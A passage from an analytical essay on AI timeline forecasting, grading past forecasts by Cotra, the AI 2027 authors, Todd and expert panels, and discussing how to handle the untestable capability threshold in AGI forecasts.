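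At Cotra's rates, effective compute grows tenfold in about two years and seven months. At Epoch AI's, it takes just under a year.

Her spending rate applies only after 2025, and she allowed for faster growth before then. In the simplified version of her model used earlier, the largest training run in 2025 costs $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her prices. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶. That is close for a forecast made five years ahead, and the comparison tests her spending and price forecasts together.

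Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would get about 30% more efficient each year, while Crox's figure was 200%. Hernandez and Brown's paper gave a halving time of 16 months for the compute required, which is an efficiency gain of only 68% per year, so Cotra's choice of a slower rate than theirs explains less than a third of the error (on a logarithmic scale). She also cited halving times of 13 months for linear programming and 13 to 36 months for six older fields. Crox's figure implies a halving time of less than eight months, which is shorter than any in the evidence Cotra had.

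Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less compute, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had expected slower progress on harder goals, so she adjusted in the wrong direction. But if the rate depends this much on the task, the threefold figure describes recent frontier models, and progress towards whatever AGI requires could be faster or slower.

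The next table shows how much this error matters if the compute requirement stays fixed. It uses the simplified version's spending and prices and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Affordable if algorithms gain 30% a year | Affordable if they gain 200% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP (short horizon) | 2037 | 2029 | 8 years |
| 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon) | 2045 | 2032 | 13 years |
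| 10³⁷ FLOP (long horizon) | 2056 | 2035 | 21 years |

For the medium horizon, also raising training compute growth to 3.6-fold a year moves the date only two years earlier, to 2030. So the algorithm error alone is enough to explain why a median in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. The smaller errors were all in the same direction, so they made the forecast even later.

Astral Codex Ten gives some credit to the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters that were little more than guesses. He had mainly criticized her assumption about hardware prices, which held up, and used algorithmic progress as a secondary example.

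None of this tests the anchors, and the forecast date still depends on the anchors even with corrected growth rates. Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022.

Davidson's model shares the error about algorithms. His date of 2043 was ten years earlier than Cotra's because he added AI's help with AI research, which the data Crox used hardly test. According to Astral Codex Ten, such feedback had barely begun to have an effect. METR's report on Anthropic is better evidence that the feedback exists, but it doesn't show how much more compute full automation needs than partial automation, the input that sets the length of Davidson's three-year transition.

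### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it includes predictions for the years along the way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each of 15 numerical predictions for 2025 into a pace, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. They averaged the paces within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, or roughly 65%.

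Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, so compute was closer to schedule than most of the other quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce, rather than how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, but it also means that nearly half of their predictions tested an input that matters less to the date.

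A mistake about the starting point can also distort a forecast's grade. The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario before METR published an experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, and it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By late 2025, its estimate of the speed-up had only reached the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, the group suggested that the grade was therefore arguably too harsh.

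An error in the level of a forecast can look like an error in its growth rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start of a year and 20% at the end, while the true figures are 0% and 10%. The speed-up has grown by exactly the predicted amount, but it has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the measured pace of progress along the scenario's timeline is zero.

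In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the predictions and the averaging method. The old and new grades are not fully comparable, because the group dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute. They kept a prediction about how much attention the public pays to AI, which was their biggest miss. A commenter pointed out that public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves, and one of the authors replied that they perhaps should have left that category out.

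AI 2027's written predictions are harder to score, but its authors judged most of them to be on schedule. It predicted AI agents that could order food or check a budget but would struggle to gain widespread use, which is roughly what happened in 2025. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was closer to zero to two months. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, unlike its section on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government consolidates its AI projects and makes acquiring compute a priority.

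The authors also convert the grade into a date by stretching the rest of the scenario's timeline. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. The choice of grade shifts the date by well under a year because little of the scenario is left before that point. The assumption that events will keep following the scenario matters more. The grade measures the speed of progress so far, but the time left also depends on whether the authors put the automated coder at the right level of ability.

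Assessments of progress also differed widely within a few months, depending on the measure. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research had one of the lowest grades. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judged that a closely related measure, the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's real contribution is unlikely to have changed that much in under three months. More likely, nobody had measured it well, in which case the August grade was too low, the November estimate is too high, or both.

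### How often the authors changed their dates

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) lists his and Kokotajlo's past median forecasts, many with the reasons they gave at the time. Kokotajlo's earliest, from 2018, was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024. The table extends the list to November 2026 with the group's later updates. The milestone changes from AGI, which they define as TED-AI, to the automated coder (AC) and then the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so dates in different rows are not always comparable.

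| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The AI 2027 models, with extra time from Lifland for possible errors |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model and METR's slowdown result (Lifland), another researcher's argument (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario (Kokotajlo), early results from a new model (Lifland) |
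| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted by judgement |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Mid-2030, from early 2032 | Faster time-horizon growth and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

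News coverage made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were. The Guardian and the Washington Post, among others, compared the scenario's 2027 date, which was its authors' most likely year, with medians from the new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can be several years earlier than its median. Some articles also attributed the new model's default date to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

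Large revisions in both directions can look like a sign that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. But anyone who is uncertain and learns something should change their forecast, sometimes by years. If a forecaster is well calibrated, nobody can predict the direction of the next revision, and on average the revisions satisfy:

sum of squared revisions ≤ initial variance

The variance measures how uncertain the forecaster initially was about the date. Each revision should reduce that uncertainty, so someone who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is overreacting or was overconfident at the start.

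Lifland's revisions in the table are roughly 2, 2, ½, 1½ and 3 years. Their squares add up to 19.5, which is what an initial standard deviation of 4.4 years would allow. That is not much uncertainty for a forecast whose median was about six years away, and he had probably allowed for more, so his revisions pass comfortably. This is only a rough check, because the rule strictly applies only to the average date of a single milestone.

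The reasons Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for changing their forecasts are less reassuring than the size of the changes. Lifland's date became about three and a half years later over the course of 2025, mostly because the group corrected one model and then replaced it with another that assumed less early help from AI (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

The 2026 revisions were based more on new evidence. For April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited rapid growth in revenue from coding agents and METR's newer results. They also gave a little weight to researchers they respected at AI companies, who kept saying publicly and privately that automated AI research would come soon. For November, Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's report, which suggested that AI was already speeding up research more than they had thought, so they had to raise the input they had lowered in December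 2025.

The November revision should have been smaller if the information was already available. thezvi argues that many people who changed their dates after METR's report were making updates they should have made earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar pace for months. He notes that six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The AI Futures Project was therefore not the only forecaster surprised.

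His criticism is fair, but he assumes that an outsider should have believed the companies, which benefit from appearing to progress quickly. Waiting for an independent investigation was reasonable. Moving a median by three years mainly because of one partly redacted report is harder to justify, especially since its estimates have wide margins of error.

The AI Futures Project's own model had given the speed-up a chance of under 4%. One surprise doesn't refute the model, because a calibrated forecaster should see an event that unlikely about once in every 25 forecasts like this. The surprise would be stronger evidence against the model if the group published many similar short-term forecasts and several failed in the same direction.

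Shared evidence did not bring Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts closer until November. Lifland's date was three years later than Kokotajlo's in April 2025 and four years later in January 2026. When a reader of the August update asked which milestones would settle the difference, Lifland agreed that the persistent gap was somewhat concerning. In November both moved their AGI dates to 2027, but they relied on the same report, so their agreement does not count as two independent confirmations.

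Another change makes the older dates harder to score. In August the group decided to assume in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. If companies or governments slow AI down, the newer forecasts will not count as wrong, and it will be unclear exactly what the older ones had predicted.

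### Forecasts that growth would level off

Forecasts that the trends will flatten also have a record. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth would probably level off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released was already above the Wharton curve. Growth continued, and METR's horizon had reached about a working week by November.

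This result tests the shape of the curve over a few months. It is strong evidence against a plateau in early 2026 but very weak evidence against one in 2028. The Wharton team's forecast probably failed because the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to where it flattens, so the failure doesn't show that growth can never level off.

Astral Codex Ten compares the failure with two older ones. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling, and official energy forecasters have predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. But the post selected these cases because people had predicted a plateau too soon. It also mentions one where growth did stop, the airspeed record, which has stood since ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h. A fair test would need trends that someone chose before knowing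 how they turned out.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, the post recommends the same rule of thumb as the AI Futures Project, that it will probably last about as long again as it already has. The version used there also gives a probability:

chance of lasting t more years = age ÷ (age + t)

If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule gives a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that it ends within two years. If the relevant trend is instead the faster growth since the start of 2024, which was not quite three years old in November 2026, the chance is about 41%. The rule helps show that anyone predicting an imminent plateau needs a specific reason. But it doesn't specify which trend's age to use, and forecasts that AGI will arrive soon depend on the younger trend.

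### Panels, researchers and company leaders

Some groups forecast the same quantities using judgement, so we can compare their records with those of trend extrapolations to see which are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and members of the public. The panel's AI experts forecast a score of 14% on one coding benchmark, but GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

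In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by this panel, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he joined the panel that August.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
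| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

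The first five rows cover forecasts of growth rates, and actual growth was faster than forecast in all of them. For example, Todd expected the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to rise from 32% in 2026 to 97% in 2030, which means the odds of solving a problem would double about every eight months. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the odds doubled about every two months.

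Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, though on a steady trend it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who had extended the recent trend would have avoided both mistakes, which is the best evidence in this record for extrapolation.

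However, extending the trend would not have beaten judgement on everything. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Naam cites figures from OpenAI that show much slower growth on real tasks at an 80% success rate, but he still grants that the forecasters have "in many cases" been "stunningly accurate".

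The survey result in the last row comes closest in the record to testing a threshold. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated how far AI was from solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar reward. They had no series of measurements leading up to such a result, just as forecasters have none leading up to AGI. If the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is correct, their median estimate was about 28 years too late. Mathematicians are still checking the proof, which could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

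The survey shows that experts can misjudge the distance to a milestone by decades, but the error can be in either direction, since Moravec's date for human-level AI was too early. The survey therefore doesn't establish that thresholds for AGI are also likely to be closer than people think.

Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done well. The leaders' success is hard to interpret because they see unreleased models and decide how much their companies spend. They can also raise more money by predicting fast progress, an incentive they would have had even if progress had been slow.

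One of the larger forecasts can soon be tested: Anthropic expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected this forecast to be clearly false by mid-2027. He thought that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast and complete a full day's engineering work more often than not. He also warned that outsiders may have to wait to judge the forecast if Anthropic doesn't release its most powerful models quickly. A clear result would be valuable because few forecasts specify both a level of ability close to AGI and a date this soon.

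### Why there are fewer tests than there seem to be

The record contains dozens of graded predictions, but most of them depend on whether the faster growth since 2024 continued. It did, so people who expected it to continue look good on benchmarks, time horizons and revenue alike. If the errors in n predictions have an average correlation r, averaging them tells an observer about as much as this number of independent predictions:

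effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the 15 numerical predictions in AI 2027 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide about as much evidence as two independent predictions. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but even at 0.2 they would be equivalent to only about four.

The choice of questions also makes forecasters who expect rapid progress look better than they would on a random sample of cognitive work. People who run forecasting panels want to ask about benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, where scores have the most room to rise. They seldom ask about abilities that AI already has or that nobody is trying to improve.

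Accurate forecasts also get more attention than inaccurate ones. Readers remember AI 2027 in part because much of it came close to what happened. Todd's scoring is less subject to this bias because he included his own misses, but he still chose which forecasts to discuss.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses a survey designed to track something like the AI 2027 view of the world. Some of the survey's forecasts for 2025 were too high. Participants who expected AGI sooner also gave higher benchmark forecasts, so for them, at least, benchmark results are some evidence about whose view of AGI is right. The results are much weaker evidence for someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

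### From eighteen months to an endpoint years away

Suppose a forecaster claimed in April 2025 that AGI would arrive by April 2030. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the claim is true only if the faster growth that began in January 2024 lasts until April 2030 and the threshold for AGI is low enough for that growth to reach it.

The record since April 2025 is evidence for the first condition. By the rule for trends of unknown cause, a trend that was 15 months old in April 2025 had a 15 in 75 chance, or 20%, of lasting another 60 months. After 19 more months of growth, in November 2026, it was 34 months old and had to last only 41 more, which raised the chance to 34 in 75, or 45%.

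The same months provide almost no evidence about the second condition, that the threshold is low enough, because people who believe it is low and people who believe it is high expected the same growth. If the forecaster gave this condition an even chance, the probability of AGI by April 2030 has risen from 10% to 23%. That is a large change for a year and a half of data and a good reason to take the forecast more seriously than in 2025. But the probability should now be 41% for someone who is 90% confident that the threshold is low enough and 5% for someone who is 10% confident, even if they agree about every measurement so far.

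## How to weigh an assumption that cannot be tested

Two people who accept every measurement so far can still put the chance of AGI by April 2030 at 41% and 5%, because they disagree about the threshold. More data on growth will not settle that disagreement soon. Forecasters and their critics have suggested handling it by giving the threshold a probability distribution, combining the model with other evidence, publishing only conditional dates, and choosing actions that do not depend on the date.

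### Giving the threshold a distribution

The forecaster lists the thresholds that seem possible, gives each a probability, and works out when the trend will reach each one. Cotra did this with her anchors. In the example below, two forecasters want to predict when coding will be automated. Both start from a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, but they assign different probabilities to the thresholds.

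| Horizon needed | Date reached | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | June 2027 | 25% | 5% |
| One work-year | July 2028 | 35% | 15% |
| 100 work-years | July 2030 | 25% | 30% |
| No finite horizon is enough | Never | 15% | 50% |
| **Chance by the end of 2028** | | **60%** | **20%** |

Both forecasters must give a probability that no finite horizon is enough, which someone who publishes only "July 2028" can avoid. They can also revise their distributions by a fixed rule when new data arrive. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations in which AI was speeding up AI progress about as much as METR's report implied, a factor of 1.7. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in those simulations was February 2027. The date became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up then grew more slowly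 than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

The usual objection is that this procedure makes a guess look like a measurement. A simulation with thousands of runs and a smooth curve would give no more information about the threshold than the table does. The November result is also weaker than it looks, because the February date comes from a narrow range of cases in the model that its builders had considered unlikely three months earlier.

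The same model can also produce very different distributions. In August, Lifland and colleagues each published a forecast for the automated coder (AC). They largely agreed on how soon it could arrive, with 10th percentiles all between January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. titotal thought even the wide ranges in AI 2027 severely understated the uncertainty.

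Forecasters can partly answer the objection by publishing two ranges, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the guessed threshold. With the threshold fixed at one work-year, doubling times between 3.6 and 7 months give dates from July 2028 to March 2030. If the threshold also varies as in the table, the dates range from June 2027 to never.

### Combining the model with an outside view

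Someone who distrusts the model can give it limited weight and rely for the rest on an outside view, such as the record of similar forecasts, a panel of experts or a prediction market:

combined probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × outside probability

Here w is the weight on the model. If the model gives a 60% chance of AGI by a certain year and the outside view gives 10%, the combined probability is 20% at w = 0.2 and 50% at w = 0.8. The midpoint is 35%, but as the table shows, a reader learns little from that number alone.

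| Case | Model | Outside view | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources disagree | 60% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| The sources nearly agree | 36% | 34% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| A more favourable outside view | 60% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 56% |

A forecaster could report 35% in either of the first two cases. In the second case, readers can use that figure whatever they think of the model. In the first, each change of 0.1 in the weight given to the model moves the forecast by five percentage points, so the disagreement is about how far to trust the model. If a plan is worthwhile only above 30%, someone relying on the midpoint of 35% would go ahead, but the full range shows that the plan makes sense only if the model deserves a weight of more than 0.4.

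The main difficulty is choosing the outside view, and this choice matters more the less someone trusts the model. At the lowest weight, the different comparison class in the last row raises the probability from 20% to 44%, nearly as much as raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 does in the first row.

Several comparison classes are defensible. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Past forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. That record is a reason to give little weight to any specific date. However, the median AGI forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, 14 years before the 2047 median in the expert survey.

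Part of that gap comes from definitions. A forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, which usually means an easier target, so its dates tend to be earlier. Long-range markets have other problems. Traders have to tie up their money for years, and a wealthy participant can move the price when few others are trading.

Sarma and colleagues also find no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI experts relative to superforecasters. The experts know the technology, but the superforecasters have the better record on other questions. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. They did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had become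 better calibrated. This is some reason to prefer researchers' forecasts of benchmarks, but it does not show that they are better at judging how far away AGI is.

A forecaster can adjust the model's weight as its predictions come true or fail. Suppose the model and the outside view start with equal weight, and the model gave a 60% chance to an event that then happens, while the outside view gave it 20%. By Bayes' rule, the odds favouring the model become three to one, so its weight rises to 0.75 and the combined probability rises from 35% to 47.5%. But if the prediction tested only the growth rate, this rule gives the model too much weight, because the model's threshold could still be wrong.

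The outside view may not be independent either. Panel members and traders read the same models and react to the same METR results, so a forecaster who combines a model's forecast with a market's may count the model twice.

### Publishing only conditional results

A more cautious forecaster could decline to give a probability and say only that coding will be automated in July 2028 if a one-year horizon is enough to automate it and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. This claim is easy to check later. If the horizon is still under a year in July 2028, the growth rate was wrong, and if it has reached a year but companies still need human programmers, the threshold was wrong.

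The reader still has to judge how likely a forecast's condition is to hold, and the conclusion may depend mostly on that judgment. Tom Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. A reader who thinks that condition is very unlikely should give the prediction much less weight than one who thinks it is very likely.

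Readers can also miss conditions that the forecaster leaves unstated. In a comment on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader calculated that an 80% horizon doubling every 125 days would reach one month in February 2029. That was only about six months earlier than a previous calculation, but another forecaster's date for full automation had moved by two years. The reader asked whether this forecaster now expected faster doublings or a shorter wait between a one-month horizon and full automation, which nobody could tell from the two dates alone.

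Conditional forecasts are most useful when the reader controls the condition. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the dates would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements, which a government can choose, unlike the threshold for AGI.

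The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same November post, the group called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Its forecast is useful as a warning of what will happen without a slowdown, but someone planning for the most likely future also has to estimate the chance that governments or companies will slow AI development.

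### Choosing actions that do not depend on the date

People who study decisions under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on a model or on probabilities, often look for actions that do reasonably well in every plausible case. The table gives invented losses, in arbitrary units, for three plans if AGI does or does not arrive by a certain year. The last two columns use the probabilities from the combined forecast.

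| Plan | Loss if AGI arrives by then | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 0 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Prepare only for late arrival | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Build capacity useful in both cases | 20 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The third plan always involves some loss, but it is the best choice at any probability between 11% and 60%. Someone who gives the model a weight of 0.2 and someone who gives it 0.8 can therefore agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the model. A planner who refuses to give probabilities can compare the plans' worst cases instead, and the third plan is best by that measure too.

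Sarma and colleagues consider some investments worth making no matter when AGI arrives, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it is far away. They want officials to state which assumption each policy depends on.

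They also recommend different signals for different kinds of policy. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities. Governments can base help for workers on observed job losses, though they would need years to build the programmes that deliver it.

Some people argue for preparing early because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues present that argument and then a good reply to it. The harms of premature regulation, such as research that nobody starts, are hard to see, and almost any precaution can look justified when compared with a possible catastrophe. The result in the table depends mainly on the loss of 100 that somebody chose for being caught unprepared.

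A plan suited to every case, as in the third row, may not exist. Without one, the choice depends on whether the probability is above or below 29%, which is inside the disputed range. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when 2027 passes without superintelligence. But he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well, so the third row may have no plan that covers the earliest date. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

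### Acting on a flawed model

titotal ended the critique of the AI 2027 models with a similar recommendation. Its main target was people who take "shoddy toy models" seriously and base life decisions on them. titotal advised readers to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could blow up in their faces if they turned out to be badly wrong.

Someone who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but not this conclusion. They argued that declining to act on short timelines is also a bet, usually based on an unstated model, such as the idea that staying in one's current job is normally right. They also argued that most people are doing almost nothing about AI, so underreaction is the greater failure of robustness. In their view, saving less for a few years, or leaving a computer science degree to work on AI safety, is a reasonable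 hedge that people can recover from if AGI takes decades.

The reply is right that inaction is a bet, but this does not make the AI 2027 model more credible. The reply's case for hedging requires only a non-negligible chance of AGI within a person's lifetime. Extreme uncertainty is enough to justify assuming that chance, so a student can hedge for this reason without a model that predicts a date.

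The reply is stronger for careers and policy, where the best actions for short and long timelines can be quite different. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might try to influence the current administration or state legislatures now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing half of each could work badly in both cases. If so, the table's third row is unavailable and the decision depends on the probability, so even rough evidence about it is valuable.

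In the discussion that followed, supporters of the AI 2027 model asked which better model titotal would use. One answer was that a formal model can be worse than none. As examples, a commenter cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake that of the United States, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify austerity and that looked much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. Another participant replied that relying on intuition is also using a model, and that intuition deserves no special trust. Both points are fair, and they favour comparing several models, including ones in which growth levels off, without giving any of them much weight in important decisions.

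One participant largely agreed with titotal that people should avoid actions that would backfire if AGI is far away, but noted that titotal had never said how likely AGI by 2030 was. Robust planning is difficult without at least a rough estimate, because a planner still has to decide which cases are plausible enough to prepare for. That decision depends on a weaker form of the threshold assumption, since listing plausible thresholds is easier than giving each a probability.

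Whether an action can be undone matters more than whether a model inspired it. A student who leaves university can return. But one commenter worried that forecasts like AI 2027 would be used to justify policies that damage relations between the United States and China and make a great-power war more likely. A policy with that kind of risk should require much better evidence than a student's choice of career.

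### What the RAND review recommends

Sarma and colleagues describe AGI forecasting as a young field built on a few models by small teams. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. A critique by titotal did much of this for one model and found several errors, which suggests that similar reviews of other models would be worthwhile.

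The review rates trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict a date. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous, because the review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce the same errors in several methods.

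For compute-based models, it recommends:

- independent replication, with tests of how much each parameter changes the result
- competing models with different structures
- "red teams" that look for ways a forecast could fail
- a shared record of what each model assumes

It also recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with standard wording for the questions. An American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 and found people and methods that were much more accurate than the baseline. Organisers could weight forecasters by their records in such tournaments, but nobody yet knows how to transfer those weights to questions about events many years away.

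The review synthesizes published work, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. Its recommendations are sensible, but none of them would measure the threshold. Replication tests the calculations, and tournaments mostly test growth rates. Competing models and red teams come closest, because they can show how much a forecast date depends on the threshold and how well justified that threshold is.

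### A procedure for reporting a forecast

A forecaster can report an untestable assumption honestly by following six steps:

1. Name the milestone and say how people will recognise it.
2. Label each input by when someone can check it.
3. Vary one input at a time over its plausible range.
4. Report which input changes the date most.
5. State in advance what evidence would change the threshold.
6. Register near-term predictions on which rival models disagree.

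The first step matters because the wording of a milestone can change what people do. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 describes AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had to work out a testable version himself.

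The simple model that Lifland and colleagues published in August suits this procedure because it has only three numerical inputs. It estimates when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model's estimate is May 2028.

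Because this milestone depends on a choice that companies are unlikely to face, the forecaster should add an observable sign, such as a leading company shipping major software for six months with no human-written code. The forecaster should also state that an automated coder is not AGI.

The next table covers steps two to four. The range for current uplift comes from evidence the forecasters cite, while the upper value for the doubling time and both values for the threshold are illustrative.

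| Input | When it can be checked | Range | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current uplift | Now, with a controlled experiment | 4 to 1.04 | September 2027 to April 2030 |
| Doubling time of the gain | Within about a year | 3.5 to 7 months | November 2027 to February 2029 |
| Uplift of an automated coder | When one exists | 10 to 100 | December 2027 to May 2029 |

Varying current uplift changes the forecast date by 31 months, more than any other input, and it is the only input that researchers could measure now. Varying the threshold over a wide range changes the date by only 17 months. The low value for uplift, 1.04, is from a METR experiment that METR thought was biased downwards, and the high value, 4, is the average from a survey of Anthropic staff in April. If the lowest realistic value is 1.2, the top of METR's range, uplift still changes the date by nearly 20 months. For this forecast,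 a better experiment on how much AI helps programmers would therefore be more useful than further argument about the threshold.

That conclusion also depends on a fourth input, the model's assumption of steady exponential growth. Lifland and colleagues expect somewhat faster growth, though they think the shape of the growth curve matters much less here than for time horizons. Varying one input at a time also misses the effect of changing inputs together. With an uplift of 1.04 and a doubling time of seven months, the automated coder would not arrive until late 2031.

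The fifth step would limit changes like the one Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April, when Kokotajlo lowered his required time horizon after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. For the uplift model, a forecaster could write that the threshold will rise above 20 if an experiment measures a tenfold uplift while companies still hire programmers for work that AI cannot do, and that it will fall if a company starts shipping software without human programmers at a lower uplift.

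Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research. These triggers are more concrete than most, but they still need details, such as how reliably AI must complete the projects. METR's 50% horizon would reach two working weeks after one more doubling, around March 2027, but reliable completion of projects that long could be years away. The review also warns against responding automatically to any trigger, since AI has passed many earlier milestones without much change in policy. A trigger for revising a forecast is easier to defend, because the forecaster can revise the forecast again.

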